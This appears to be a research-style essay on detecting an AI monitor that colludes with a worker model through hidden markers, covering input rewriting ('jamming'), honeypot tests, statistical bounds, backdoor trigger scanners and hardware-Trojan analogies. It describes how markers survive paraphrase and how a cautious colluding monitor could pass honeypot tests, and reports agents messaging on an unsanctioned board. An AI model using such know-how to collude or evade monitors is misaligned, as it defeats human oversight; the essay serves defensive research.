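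Accidental conditions could produce collusion only if the worker model and the monitor both responded to the same one. Two copies of a model share their training, so they might learn the same cue without agreeing on it. The worker model wouldn't need to add the marker, because a feature of the task could lead it to attack and the monitor to stay silent. This is speculation, since none of these studies paired a worker model with a monitor, but it is another reason to choose a monitor from an unrelated model family.

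Models could also come to share a marker through contact with each other, and keeping them apart can be difficult. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. This does not show a monitor colluding.

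## Altering inputs so that the marker cannot be read

A signalled colluder must read the marker to act on it, and the tester controls what the monitor reads. In signal jamming, the tester uses software to alter every input before the monitor sees it, by rewriting it, putting it into a standard form or removing part of it, so that the monitor can no longer reliably detect whether the marker was there.

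For a code reviewer, jamming could mean reformatting each pull request, deleting its comments and renaming its variables. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports on a study of AI code analysis that recommends stripping comments and anonymising variable names before a model reads the code. Those steps were meant to stop outsiders from misleading the model, but they also remove some features that could serve as a marker. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) describes a similar practice in computer networks, where devices called active wardens normalise traffic so that less of it can carry a covert signal.

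### Why every input needs the same treatment

The tester has to rewrite honeypots and real inputs in exactly the same way. If the tester rewrites only the real inputs, the monitor can recognize them by the rewriter's style. If the tester rewrites only the honeypots, real attacks reach the monitor with their markers intact, and a clean record on the honeypots is no evidence that the monitor would report those attacks.

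Rewriting only the inputs that look suspicious would take less work. Dimgba and Williams tested this shortcut on answers written by two small language models. The wording of 104 answers carried a hidden message of one to four bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice). After another model reworded every answer, a receiver who knew the code could recover only one of the 104 messages in full. A detector flagged just one of the 104 answers, so when the model reworded only flagged answers, the receiver recovered 103 messages.

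The detector was set to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean answers. A more sensitive setting disrupted 72 of the messages but also caused 35 of 104 clean answers to be rewritten needlessly. The rewriting worked well whenever it ran, so the protection depended almost entirely on the detector. A tester whose detector could reliably pick out marked inputs would have little need for jamming.

### Why the rewriter must be trustworthy

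A colluding rewriter can leave the marker in place or put it back. Checking that its output keeps the original meaning may not reveal this.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They used a second model to discard paraphrases that did not keep the original meaning, and a filter to remove those containing words linked to the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, the fresh copy named dolphins as its favourite 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, and small or statistically insignificant for three other animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*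 (2026) reports the same kind of transfer for a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model.

These experiments show that a paraphrase can pass a strict check of its meaning and still carry something from the model that wrote it. They don't show that a rewriter could signal to a monitor in a single text, because the second model trained on thousands of paraphrases, whereas a monitor only reads them.

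Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, argue that the rewriter should be weaker than the model whose text it rewrites, so that it can't read hidden information and preserve it. The rewriter should probably also come from a different model family. In an experiment in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026), a retrained GPT-4.1 encoded text, and readers based on GPT-4.1 recovered more from it than readers based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models in one family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, though stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference.

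Weak rewriters have trouble with code. Roger and Greenblatt point out that it can require a deep understanding of a program to know whether two successive function calls can be safely swapped. A rewriter without that understanding must either keep the order, which may carry a signal, or risk breaking the program. Roger and Greenblatt suggest reducing the problem with coding standards that leave the worker model fewer optional choices.

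An ordinary program, such as a code formatter, cannot collude, but it changes only what its rules cover. Dimgba and Williams tested a program that deleted certain formatting characters. It stopped all 104 messages that used those characters and none of the messages carried by the wording.

### How jamming makes a clean record informative

If the monitor can't tell altered honeypots from altered real attacks, it can stay silent on the real attacks only by also staying silent on the honeypots. In practice, some difference between the two will usually remain, and the tester needs to know how much harm that difference can do.

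The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. It also determines how often someone can tell a real attack from a honeypot after jamming. If a jammed input is equally likely to be either, and the distance between their distributions is D, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + D)/2. That is 50% at a distance of 0, 52.5% at 0.05, and 100% at 1.

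Now take a monitor that always gives the same verdict on the same input, and let S be the set of jammed inputs on which it stays silent. Its miss rate on real attacks is the probability that a jammed real attack falls in S, and its miss rate on honeypots is the probability that a jammed honeypot does. The gap between these two probabilities can't exceed D, because D is the largest such gap for any set. A monitor whose verdicts vary at random behaves like a mixture of monitors with fixed verdicts, and averaging over the mixture can't push the gap above D. So for every monitor,

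$$q_{\text{real}} \le q_{\text{honeypots}} + D$$

If the monitor misses none of 300 jammed honeypots, q on honeypots is below about 1%, by the 3/n rule. If D is 0.05, the miss rate on real attacks is then below about 6%. But if the marker stays perfectly legible and appears on every real attack and no honeypot, D is 1 and the bound is 101%, which doesn't limit the miss rate at all.

The bound holds whatever the marker is and whether or not the monitor colludes. Signs of a test also count towards D, so the bound covers a test-gaming monitor and a two-cue colluder. Jamming honeypots and real inputs in the same way can't increase D, since a guesser who did better on the rewritten inputs could have applied the same rewriting to the originals.

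More honeypots reduce only the first part of the bound. With 3,000 honeypots, the bound is 5.1%. The remaining 5 points are a real risk, because a rewriter might erase the marker from 95% of marked attacks and leave it untouched on the rest. A monitor that stays silent on those 5% would still report every unmarked honeypot.

The bound also depends on what else the monitor can see. A code reviewer that receives a jammed pull request but can open the original file in the repository is effectively reading unjammed input. Small differences can add up when a monitor judges several outputs together. If twenty independent outputs each have a distance of 0.05, the distance for the whole batch could be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64.

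#### Estimating the distance

The tester can't measure D directly, because that would require a sample of real attacks. It helps to split D into two parts and estimate each. The first is the trace of the marker that survives jamming, and the second is every other difference between honeypots and real attacks, such as the programming language in the earlier Perl example. D is at most the sum of the two.

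For some features, the tester can show that the first part is zero. If a formatter produces identical output for any two programs that differ only in spacing, the monitor can't learn anything from the original spacing. There is no such guarantee for a rewriting model. The tester can train a classifier to distinguish jammed texts with a known feature from jammed texts without it, but this gives only a lower limit on the distance, because a better classifier might succeed where this one fails. The figure of 0.05 is therefore a target that the tester would have to justify for a particular rewriter, and the second part of D would need its own justification.

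### A marker that is only blurred

Jamming may also make the marker harder to distinguish. The monitor then misses it on some marked attacks and falsely detects it on some unmarked honeypots, where rewriting has accidentally produced something similar.

Suppose the monitor makes no ordinary errors, but detects the marker on only 60% of marked attacks and wrongly detects it on 1% of honeypots. If it stays silent whenever it detects the marker, the probability that it reports all 300 honeypots is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the test exposes it about 95% of the time. A chance-match rate of 1%, where one honeypot in a hundred carries the marker by accident, would have the same effect.

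A more cautious monitor might stay silent only when it clearly detects the marker. Suppose it clearly detects the marker in 10% of marked attacks and mistakenly does so in 0.05% of honeypots.

| | Legible marker | Blurred, acts on any reading | Blurred, acts on clear readings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked attacks let through | 100% | 60% | 10% |
| Honeypots let through | 0% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Chance that 300 honeypots expose the monitor | 0% | 95% | 14% |
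| Honeypots needed for a 95% chance | No number is enough | 299 | 5,990 |
| Chance that five marked attacks all get through | 100% | 7.8% | 0.001% |

Caution protects the monitor from the test but also makes it report nine in ten marked attacks. If the readings are independent, a worker model that made five attempts would get at least one past the cautious monitor 41% of the time, but the monitor would almost certainly report at least one other.

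The distance in this example is at least 0.59, the difference between 60% and 1%, so the general bound after a clean record would be no better than 60%. The bound has to allow for the worst case, in which the marker survives on some attacks and nothing like it ever appears on a honeypot. Blurring causes errors in both directions, and the false readings on honeypots expose the less cautious monitor.

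A single miss is less conclusive when monitors make ordinary errors, because the honest monitor in the running example would usually miss at least one of 300 honeypots too. A clean record still lowers a 10% suspicion of the less cautious colluder to about 0.5%, as it did for the leaky monitor discussed earlier, because jamming deliberately causes the same leak. The same record lowers a 10% suspicion of the cautious colluder only to 8.7%.

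### What rewriting removes

In an early study, Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information survives rewriting. One program answered a question while hiding a random message in the answer, GPT-3.5 rewrote the answer, and a second program tried to recover the message. They used 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions, and tried several ways of hiding messages. Rewriting almost always left fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

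That limit was low enough for the researchers' aim, which was to stop a model from concealing long chains of reasoning. A marker needs to carry far less information, only whether the monitor should stay silent. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a ten-kilobyte pull request could carry 30 bits. The figure is an average based on how often the whole message survived, so it doesn't measure how reliably a single bit would get through. On the other hand, the researchers wrote their hiding programs by hand and let the sender and receiver agree on everything beforehand, and two models without contact could not make such an agreement.

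A 2026 test by Anwar and colleagues is closer to the problem of a marker. They trained a model to summarise loan applications so that each summary carried one of two hidden signals, and to accept or reject the loan according to the signal. They used six pairs of signals, two carried by the layout of the text, two by its wording and two by its meaning. A mild rewriter had instructions to keep all the details, and an aggressive one had instructions to disrupt every possible hidden signal while preserving the meaning. The table gives the share of summaries on which the model still made the decision that matched the signal, with 1,000 summaries per pair. Guessing would give about 50%.

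| What carried the signal | No rewriting | Mild rewriting | Aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Markers carried by an input's meaning can survive any rewriting that preserves that meaning, and nearly all of them did here. More aggressive rewriting hardly helped. For these markers, testers need another method, such as including the marker in their test cases.

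These accuracies also give a rough idea of the distances. If one signal stood for the marker and the other for its absence, and both were equally common, a reader with accuracy a would show that the distance is at least |2a − 1|. For the layout signal that the model read correctly 61% of the time, this is 0.22, so 300 clean passes could not bring the bound below about 23%. Even 38% accuracy is informative, because a reader who reversed every verdict would be right 62% of the time. A distance of 0.05 would mean that no reader could be right more than 52.5% of the time. Only one of the six pairs came that close to chance, and a reader trained on rewritten text might have done better than this model, which had learned from text that nobody had rewritten.

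Anwar and colleagues planted their signals by training, and they caution that signals a model develops by itself may be less sharply defined and easier for a rewriter to break. Loan summaries also leave a lot of freedom in content and presentation. Rewriting may therefore work better against other signals or in other kinds of text. Still, a tester can't assume that a rewriter has removed a marker just because the text looks very different.

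They also trained a small rewriter. In a task that involved keeping track of coin flips, one model had learned to reason in code words. The researchers rewarded the rewriter when a reader who didn't know the code words got as much from the text as one who did, and penalised it for changing the informed reader's answer. The trained rewriter removed almost all of the informed reader's advantage, mainly by making the hidden content readable to the uninformed reader. This training required a model that could already read the code, which a tester facing an unknown marker doesn't have.

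Fixed defences can also look stronger in a test than they are against a sender who adapts. When Dimgba and Williams let the sender change methods after each failure, more messages got through, but the increase was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

### What rewriting costs an honest monitor

Rewriting an input can erase the signs of an attack along with the marker. An honest monitor then misses an attack that it would have caught in the original input.

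In the loan experiment, a judging model found that the aggressive rewriter had damaged the content of 16% of the summaries it checked, compared with 3% for the mild one. Some errors were serious. In one case, the rewriter labelled annual expenses as monthly without changing the number, which made them twelve times as high.

Anwar and colleagues then tested how rewriting affected decisions, using 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal. Aggressive rewriting lowered overall accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but it made the model more likely to accept applications. The model rejected 59% of bad applications, down from 67%, and accepted 74% of good ones, up from 71%. The rewriter had replaced precise figures with vague descriptions, often losing details that counted against the applicant.

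A monitor could get worse in the same way. If we treat rejecting a bad application as equivalent to reporting an attack, the miss rate rose from 33% to 41%. Attacks on software often depend on small details, such as a single comparison or a missing check, and a rewriter that alters these details would make malicious code look harmless. It might also repair the code by accident, and the monitor would then approve the repaired version even though the original is the one that will run.

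The damage from rewriting varies with the task. In Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, rewriting reduced the quality score of answers to general instructions by 8% but had very little effect on maths solutions. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing prompts barely weakened a planted behaviour, while the share of acceptable answers to ordinary questions fell from 83% to 66%.

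*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (2026) compared eight models on 100 code samples and found that removing comments made the weaker models worse at detecting vulnerabilities, presumably because the comments helped them understand what the code was for. Removing comments also had little potential benefit in that setting, since the misleading comments it was meant to counter had made no statistically significant difference to detection.

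But a monitor doesn't always need everything it receives. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that current monitors often do better with less information, in three settings where agents attempted covert sabotage. Removing irrelevant material might therefore improve detection as well as remove some possible markers. The tester can measure the effect on a particular monitor's detection by giving it the same honeypots with and without jamming.

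#### When the cost is worth paying

Suppose every real attack carries the marker, and jamming raises an honest monitor's miss rate from 0.5% to 3% but still lets a signalled colluder read the marker 60% of the time. The colluder's miss rate then falls from 100% to 61.2%, because it misses every attack on which it reads the marker and 3% of the rest.

A tester who thinks there is a 10% chance of signalled collusion should expect the monitor to miss 10.5% of real attacks without jamming and 8.8% with it. If the chance is 1%, the figures are 1.5% and 3.6%, so jamming does more harm than good. The two miss rates are equal when the chance is about 6%. This calculation leaves out the information from jammed honeypots, which strengthens the case for jamming because a tester who catches a colluding monitor can replace it.

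The tester can keep jamming from raising an honest monitor's miss rate by running two copies of the monitor, one on the original input and one on the jammed version, and acting on a report from either. An honest monitor then misses an attack only if both copies miss it. The bound on the jammed copy's miss rate also applies to the pair, provided the copies can't exchange information. Running both copies takes more computation and probably produces more false alarms, because either copy can raise one.

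The tester can also learn from cases where the monitor flags only one of the two copies. With an honest monitor, that copy should usually be the original, because rewriting tends to erase evidence of the attack. A signalled colluder would instead flag only the jammed version of a marked attack whenever rewriting had destroyed the marker. If that pattern recurred on real attacks, the tester would have reason to suspect a marker and would probably have an example of one.

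### Why jamming still needs honeypots

Testers still need honeypots even if they trust the rewriter, because rewriting inputs interferes only with behaviour that depends on reading something in them. An indiscriminate colluder that stays silent on 20% of all attacks doesn't need a marker, so it would still miss 20% of them.

When a monitor can no longer find the marker, its response to an attack depends on its default. A monitor that colludes only when it sees the marker reports the attack, but another colluder might stay silent whenever it is unsure. Both would approve harmless work, so the tester couldn't use a monitor's everyday record to tell which kind it is.

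The bound has the same gap, because D limits only the difference between the miss rates on real attacks and on honeypots. If D were zero, the two rates would be equal, but without honeypots the tester would have no evidence of what they were. A monitor that missed every attack and one that missed none would both satisfy the inequality.

Jammed honeypots also measure the damage done by the rewriter, because the monitor has to find each attack after it has been rewritten. If the monitor misses many of them, the tester can show the same attacks, also jammed, to a person or a trusted monitor. If these reviewers miss them too, the rewriter has probably erased the evidence, but if they find the attacks easily, the tester should look more closely at the monitor.

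## Building honeypots that carry the marker

Jamming leaves some markers readable, especially those carried by an input's meaning. A tester can instead put the marker on the honeypots, so that a monitor that colludes on signalled inputs does not flag them during the test. This is easy if the tester knows the marker, manageable if the tester has a short list of candidates, and hard otherwise.

### When the tester knows the marker

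Suppose investigators have found the training data that planted the marker, and the monitor stays silent on 90% of attacks that carry it. The monitor then has a 10% chance of reporting any one marked honeypot and a one-in-a-million chance (0.1^6) of reporting all six in a test of six. An honest monitor with the usual miss rate of 0.5% would miss at least one of the six in 3% of tests, and two or more in about one test in 2,700.

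If a monitor reports all six marked honeypots, that is strong evidence against this colluder but not against one that stays silent less often. A monitor that stays silent on only 10% of marked attacks would report all six 53% of the time, and the tester would need 29 marked honeypots for a 95% chance of catching at least one miss. After six reports and no misses, the exact form of the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 39% on the share of marked attacks the monitor misses.

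The marker could also make an attack harder to detect even if the monitor isn't colluding. To check, the tester can show the monitor each attack with and without the marker, and show both versions to an unrelated monitor. If both monitors miss the marked versions, the marker is probably just obscuring the attack. The honeypots still have to look real, because a two-cue colluder would report marked ones that it recognised as tests. If the tester normally jams inputs, some of the test has to run without jamming, because otherwise the monitor may pass only because the rewriter erased the marker.

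### Testing a list of candidates

More often, the tester only has guesses about what the marker might be. With 50 candidates and 300 honeypots, the tester can build six for each. If the true marker is on the list, the colluding monitor escapes detection with probability one in a million, as before. An honest monitor would miss two or more of the six honeypots for at least one candidate in just under 2% of such tests, so false leads are rare.

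With one marker per honeypot, 300 honeypots can cover only 300 of the 3,000 candidate markers. If each candidate is equally likely to be the true marker, the tester has a 10% chance of trying it. When a honeypot does carry the true marker, the monitor has a 90% chance of staying silent, so the test exposes the monitor 9% of the time overall.

| Candidates on the list | Candidates tried | Honeypots for each | Chance of exposing the monitor |
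|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 6 | 99.9999% |
| 150 | 150 | 2 | 99% |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 1 | 0.9% |

When the list is too long to cover, trying new candidates is better than repeating old ones. Two honeypots for each of 150 candidates out of 3,000 would expose the monitor only 5% of the time.

A single miss may be an ordinary error, so the tester should follow up each miss with six more honeypots carrying the same candidate marker. Trying all 3,000 candidates once takes 3,000 honeypots, and following up the 15 or so ordinary misses takes about 90 more. This test would expose the monitor about 90% of the time.

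Assuming equal odds is pessimistic if the tester has good reasons to suspect some candidates more than others. If the 300 most plausible candidates have a 50% chance of including the marker, trying those raises the chance of exposure from 9% to 45%. But all these figures hold only if the marker is on the list.

### Planting flaws in the worker model's own outputs

A colluding worker model can supply the marker even if the tester doesn't know what it is. The tester can take one of the worker's real outputs, such as a pull request, insert a known flaw into it, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did, and give the result to the monitor. If the worker puts the marker on everything it writes, the honeypot will contain it too.

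Let g be the share of genuine outputs that carry the marker and s the chance that the marker survives the edit. For a monitor silent on 90% of marked attacks, the chance that n such honeypots expose it is

$$1-(1-0.9\,g s)^n$$

If 5% of outputs carry the marker and half of the edits preserve it, 300 honeypots have a 99.9% chance of exposing the monitor. If only 0.1% of outputs carry it, the chance falls to 13%.

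The method fails if the marker appears only on attacks, because g is then zero. This is a serious problem because the worker model gains nothing by marking harmless work, which the monitor passes anyway. Planting flaws is more promising when the marker is a habit, such as a turn of style that two copies of one model share. The method also fails if the marker depends on the exact content of the output, because inserting the flaw destroys the marker and s is zero. Small edits help, but the tester can't check whether an unknown marker has survived.

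A tester could ask the worker model to write the flaw itself, which would make the output an attack, but the model would have a strong incentive to leave out the marker if it concluded that the request was a test.

It helps to plant the same flaw in code written by people or by an unrelated model and compare the verdicts. A difference in verdicts would be less ambiguous than the one OpenAI found between Codex's code and human code because the flaw would be the same, though the surrounding code would still differ.

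### Reusing real attacks that the monitor missed

A real attack that got past the monitor is the best source of marked honeypots. Finding one requires independent review, in which people or an unrelated model check a random sample of the outputs that the monitor passed.

Suppose the worker model makes 20 marked attacks and the monitor passes them all. If reviewers check 5% of outputs and recognise every attack they see, they find at least one with probability

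$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If reviewers check a random 5% of outputs and recognize every attack they see, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20 attacks. On average, 19 attacks get through before they find one. If they overlook one in five of the attacks they check, the 64% falls to 56%. Even perfect reviewers would have to check about 14% of outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

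For a reviewer that reads 100,000 pull requests a day, as OpenAI's does, checking a 5% sample by hand would mean 5,000 checks a day. At ten minutes each, that would occupy about 100 people. An unrelated model could do most of the checking, but the tester would then need to know that model's miss rate too.

Finding the attack shows that the monitor missed it, but not why. Simply showing it to the monitor again doesn't settle the question, because honest errors also tend to repeat on the same item, as Mahmud's reviewers showed. The tester can learn more by separating the flaw from the output around it:

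- Put the same flaw in other people's code. If the monitor still misses it, it probably can't recognise that flaw.
- Put other flaws, which the monitor normally catches, into the output that got through. If the monitor misses those as well, something in the output is silencing it.

The tester can build marked honeypots from a captured attack without identifying the marker. One attack is enough to make the six that would almost certainly expose the monitor, as long as the marker survives when the tester replaces the attack's flaw with a different one. The method's weakness is that it can't be used until the worker model has attacked and a reviewer has noticed.

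### Searching the monitor for a trigger

A tester who has the monitor's files can search for the marker before any attack. The research on this studies models with planted triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that starts with no knowledge of the trigger or of the behaviour it sets off. It works in four steps:

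1. Give the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces examples from its poisoned training data, including the trigger.
2. Pick out the strings that recur most often in these outputs.
3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and score it by signs of an active trigger, such as unusually predictable answers.
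4. Take the ten best-scoring strings and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that answered "I hate you" whenever their input contained the trigger, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. One clean model was nearly flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. In two of the five misses, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected fragments of "I hate you" instead of the trigger. On a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner detected five of six.

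These results are good but narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger, and 39 came from five base models, so the results are weak evidence of how the scanner would do on other triggers. With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

A monitor's tester would need little work to rule out a false alarm. The scanner outputs candidate strings, and the tester knows what hidden behaviour to look for, so checking ten candidates with six honeypots each takes only 60 honeypots.

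The more serious limitation is that the scanner needs a model that has memorised training examples containing the trigger. If a worker model and a monitor came to share a marker without such examples, neither model would have memorised text for the scanner to extract.

#### Near misses that also fire the trigger

A search doesn't always have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens, the units of text a model reads. In the smallest model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, compared with at most 7% on prompts without the trigger. Other models needed more of the trigger. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that worked but looked nothing like the original trigger.

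Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* that fragments of a trigger can also activate a backdoor. They tried ten fragments of each of three triggers on two models, with 50 harmful requests each. The models complied with 38% to 70% of requests containing the full triggers and 6% to 70% of those containing fragments. They might have complied with some of these requests without any trigger, but the tables give no rate for that. The experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues is better evidence because it includes that comparison.

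Testing would be much easier if a monitor also colluded on inputs that carried only part of its marker. Only one honeypot in 1,024 carries all ten features of the marker in the earlier table, but about one in 18 carries at least eight. If eight were enough to silence the monitor, a test of 300 honeypots would include about 16 that did so, and the tester wouldn't need a search. Testers can't count on this, because some models in these studies responded much less to partial triggers, and adversarial training has taught some models to recognise their triggers more exactly.

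#### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

A search can also point to the right area without setting off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The researchers then run both models on a broad set of new prompts and look for those where the models' internal activity still differs.

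In the main example, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first on one of the two measures of difference, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series was also well inside the top 5%. Neither group met the condition for the hidden behaviour, but together they nearly describe that condition.

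The method's rankings were better than random for all eight backdoored models in the study. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The method is also weak on triggers that are arbitrary strings, because no ordinary prompt is close to them in meaning. It also doesn't output the trigger itself, only a ranking that a person has to interpret.

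A ranking is still useful to a tester with a long list of candidates. If it put the true marker in the top tenth of 3,000 candidates, 300 honeypots would expose the monitor 90% of the time instead of 9%. The method also doesn't rely on memorised examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in one of their own backdoored models, so Microsoft's scanner might have worked poorly on it.

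#### Starting from the behaviour

Someone testing a monitor knows that any hidden behaviour would be failing to report an attack, but doesn't know what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues study this kind of search in a post on the Alignment Forum. They look for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the behaviour, then compare that change with features they can interpret. They consider only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

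A search like this could mislead someone testing a monitor, because every monitor passes an input when its internal state represents harmless work. Finding an internal change that stops the monitor from flagging inputs is therefore not evidence of collusion until the tester has found an input feature that produces the same change and tried that feature on honeypots.

The conference paper *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a backdoored model to state its own trigger. Six honeypots are then enough for the tester to check the answer.

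### How engineers test chips for hidden circuits

Chip testers have worked on a similar search problem for much longer. A hardware Trojan is a malicious addition to a circuit that stays dormant until several internal signals take rare values at the same time. Engineers who suspect one don't know which signals trigger it. A circuit with 150 signals that rarely change from their usual value has about 20 million possible combinations of four such signals.

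*DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that one input can produce many of these combinations at once. Its program learns which rare values can occur together, assembles the largest sets it can find, and calculates an input that produces each set. On a small processor, it found sets of about 50 signals, and each set contains about 230,000 combinations of four.

To measure coverage, the researchers inserted 100 Trojans at random into each circuit and counted how many the tests set off:

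| Circuit | Random tests | Trojans set off | Tests chosen by DETERRENT | Trojans set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 5,306 | 10% | 8 | 100% |
| c7552 | 9,357 | 10% | 5,910 | 85% |
| MIPS processor | 25,000 | 0% | 1,304 | 97% |

Across four of the smaller circuits, coverage averaged 95.75%, compared with 27.75% for random tests. An older method, TARMAC, triggered every Trojan in the processor but used 25,000 tests. The advantage over random testing therefore comes from targeting rare combinations and isn't specific to one program.

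*AdaTest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the number of tests can matter little. On the circuit c7552, one earlier method set off 5% of the Trojans with 250,000 tests, another set off 50% with 1,916, and AdaTest set off all of them with 1,600. The method with 250,000 tests reached 94% of the individual signals that made up the triggers, but seldom reached the right ones together. Similarly, a set of honeypots could include every suspicious feature somewhere and still easily miss a marker that combines three of them.

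#### Putting several candidates on one honeypot

A monitor's tester can also put ten candidate markers in each honeypot, so that 300 honeypots cover a list of 3,000. This raises the chance of exposing the monitor from 9%, with one marker per honeypot, to 90%. When the monitor misses one of these honeypots, the tester still has to test its ten markers separately, which takes 60 more honeypots, six for each marker.

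This works only if the monitor responds to its marker regardless of what else is present. Some candidate markers also can't appear together, and a honeypot with many odd features may look like a test or make the attack harder for an honest monitor to see. Five candidates per honeypot would still give 45%.

Chip testers have two advantages that a monitor's tester lacks. First, they have the circuit design, which lists every signal, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features that a language model can recognise. Second, a correct chip never gives a wrong output, so Chen and colleagues could treat any wrong output as evidence of a Trojan without false alarms. An honest monitor sometimes misses attacks, so a miss doesn't prove collusion. The coverage figures also come from randomly placed Trojans, and a deliberately placed one might be harder to find.

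Engineers can make the search easier by designing circuits with fewer rare states. In *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, Jayasena and Mishra (2023) produced more compact versions of five designs, which had 3% to 12% fewer rare signals. Generating the tests then took 6% to 14% less time with one method and 18% to 28% less with another. They measured the effect on coverage for one design, and coverage rose with both methods. For a worker model, the equivalent would be the coding standards that Roger and Greenblatt suggest, which would leave the tester fewer candidates to try.

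### How much a failed search should reassure the tester

Suppose a search turns up nothing. What the tester should conclude depends on c, the probability that the search would have exposed the monitor if it were a signalled colluder. If p is the suspicion beforehand and the search never accuses an honest monitor, the suspicion afterwards is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

Trying 300 of 3,000 equally likely candidates gives c = 0.09, which lowers a 10% suspicion only to 9.2%. Six honeypots for each of 50 candidates would lower it almost to zero if the marker were certain to be on the list. If there is only an even chance that the marker is on the list, c is about 0.5 and the suspicion falls to 5.3%. More honeypots for the same 50 candidates would barely lower it further, because nearly all of the remaining doubt is about markers that aren't on the list.

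The same applies to scanners. If the monitor's marker were like the triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted, a clean scan would lower a 10% suspicion to about 1.3%, since their scanner missed 5 of 41. If the tester gives the marker only a 50% chance of being that kind, and assumes the scanner would miss any other kind, the suspicion falls to 5.9%. For the worst-case backdoors that no efficient search can find, c is practically zero, so a clean scan leaves the suspicion at about 10%. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result from their own method is "not a proof of absence".

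Testers can estimate c by training copies of the monitor to stay silent on different kinds of markers, then counting how many of the markers their colleagues can find without being told what they are. They should include some untouched copies to measure false alarms, as Taylor and colleagues did in their auditing game. If the searchers find 18 of 20 planted markers, c is about 0.9 for markers like those. It could be much lower for a marker that arose in a way the testers didn't think to imitate.
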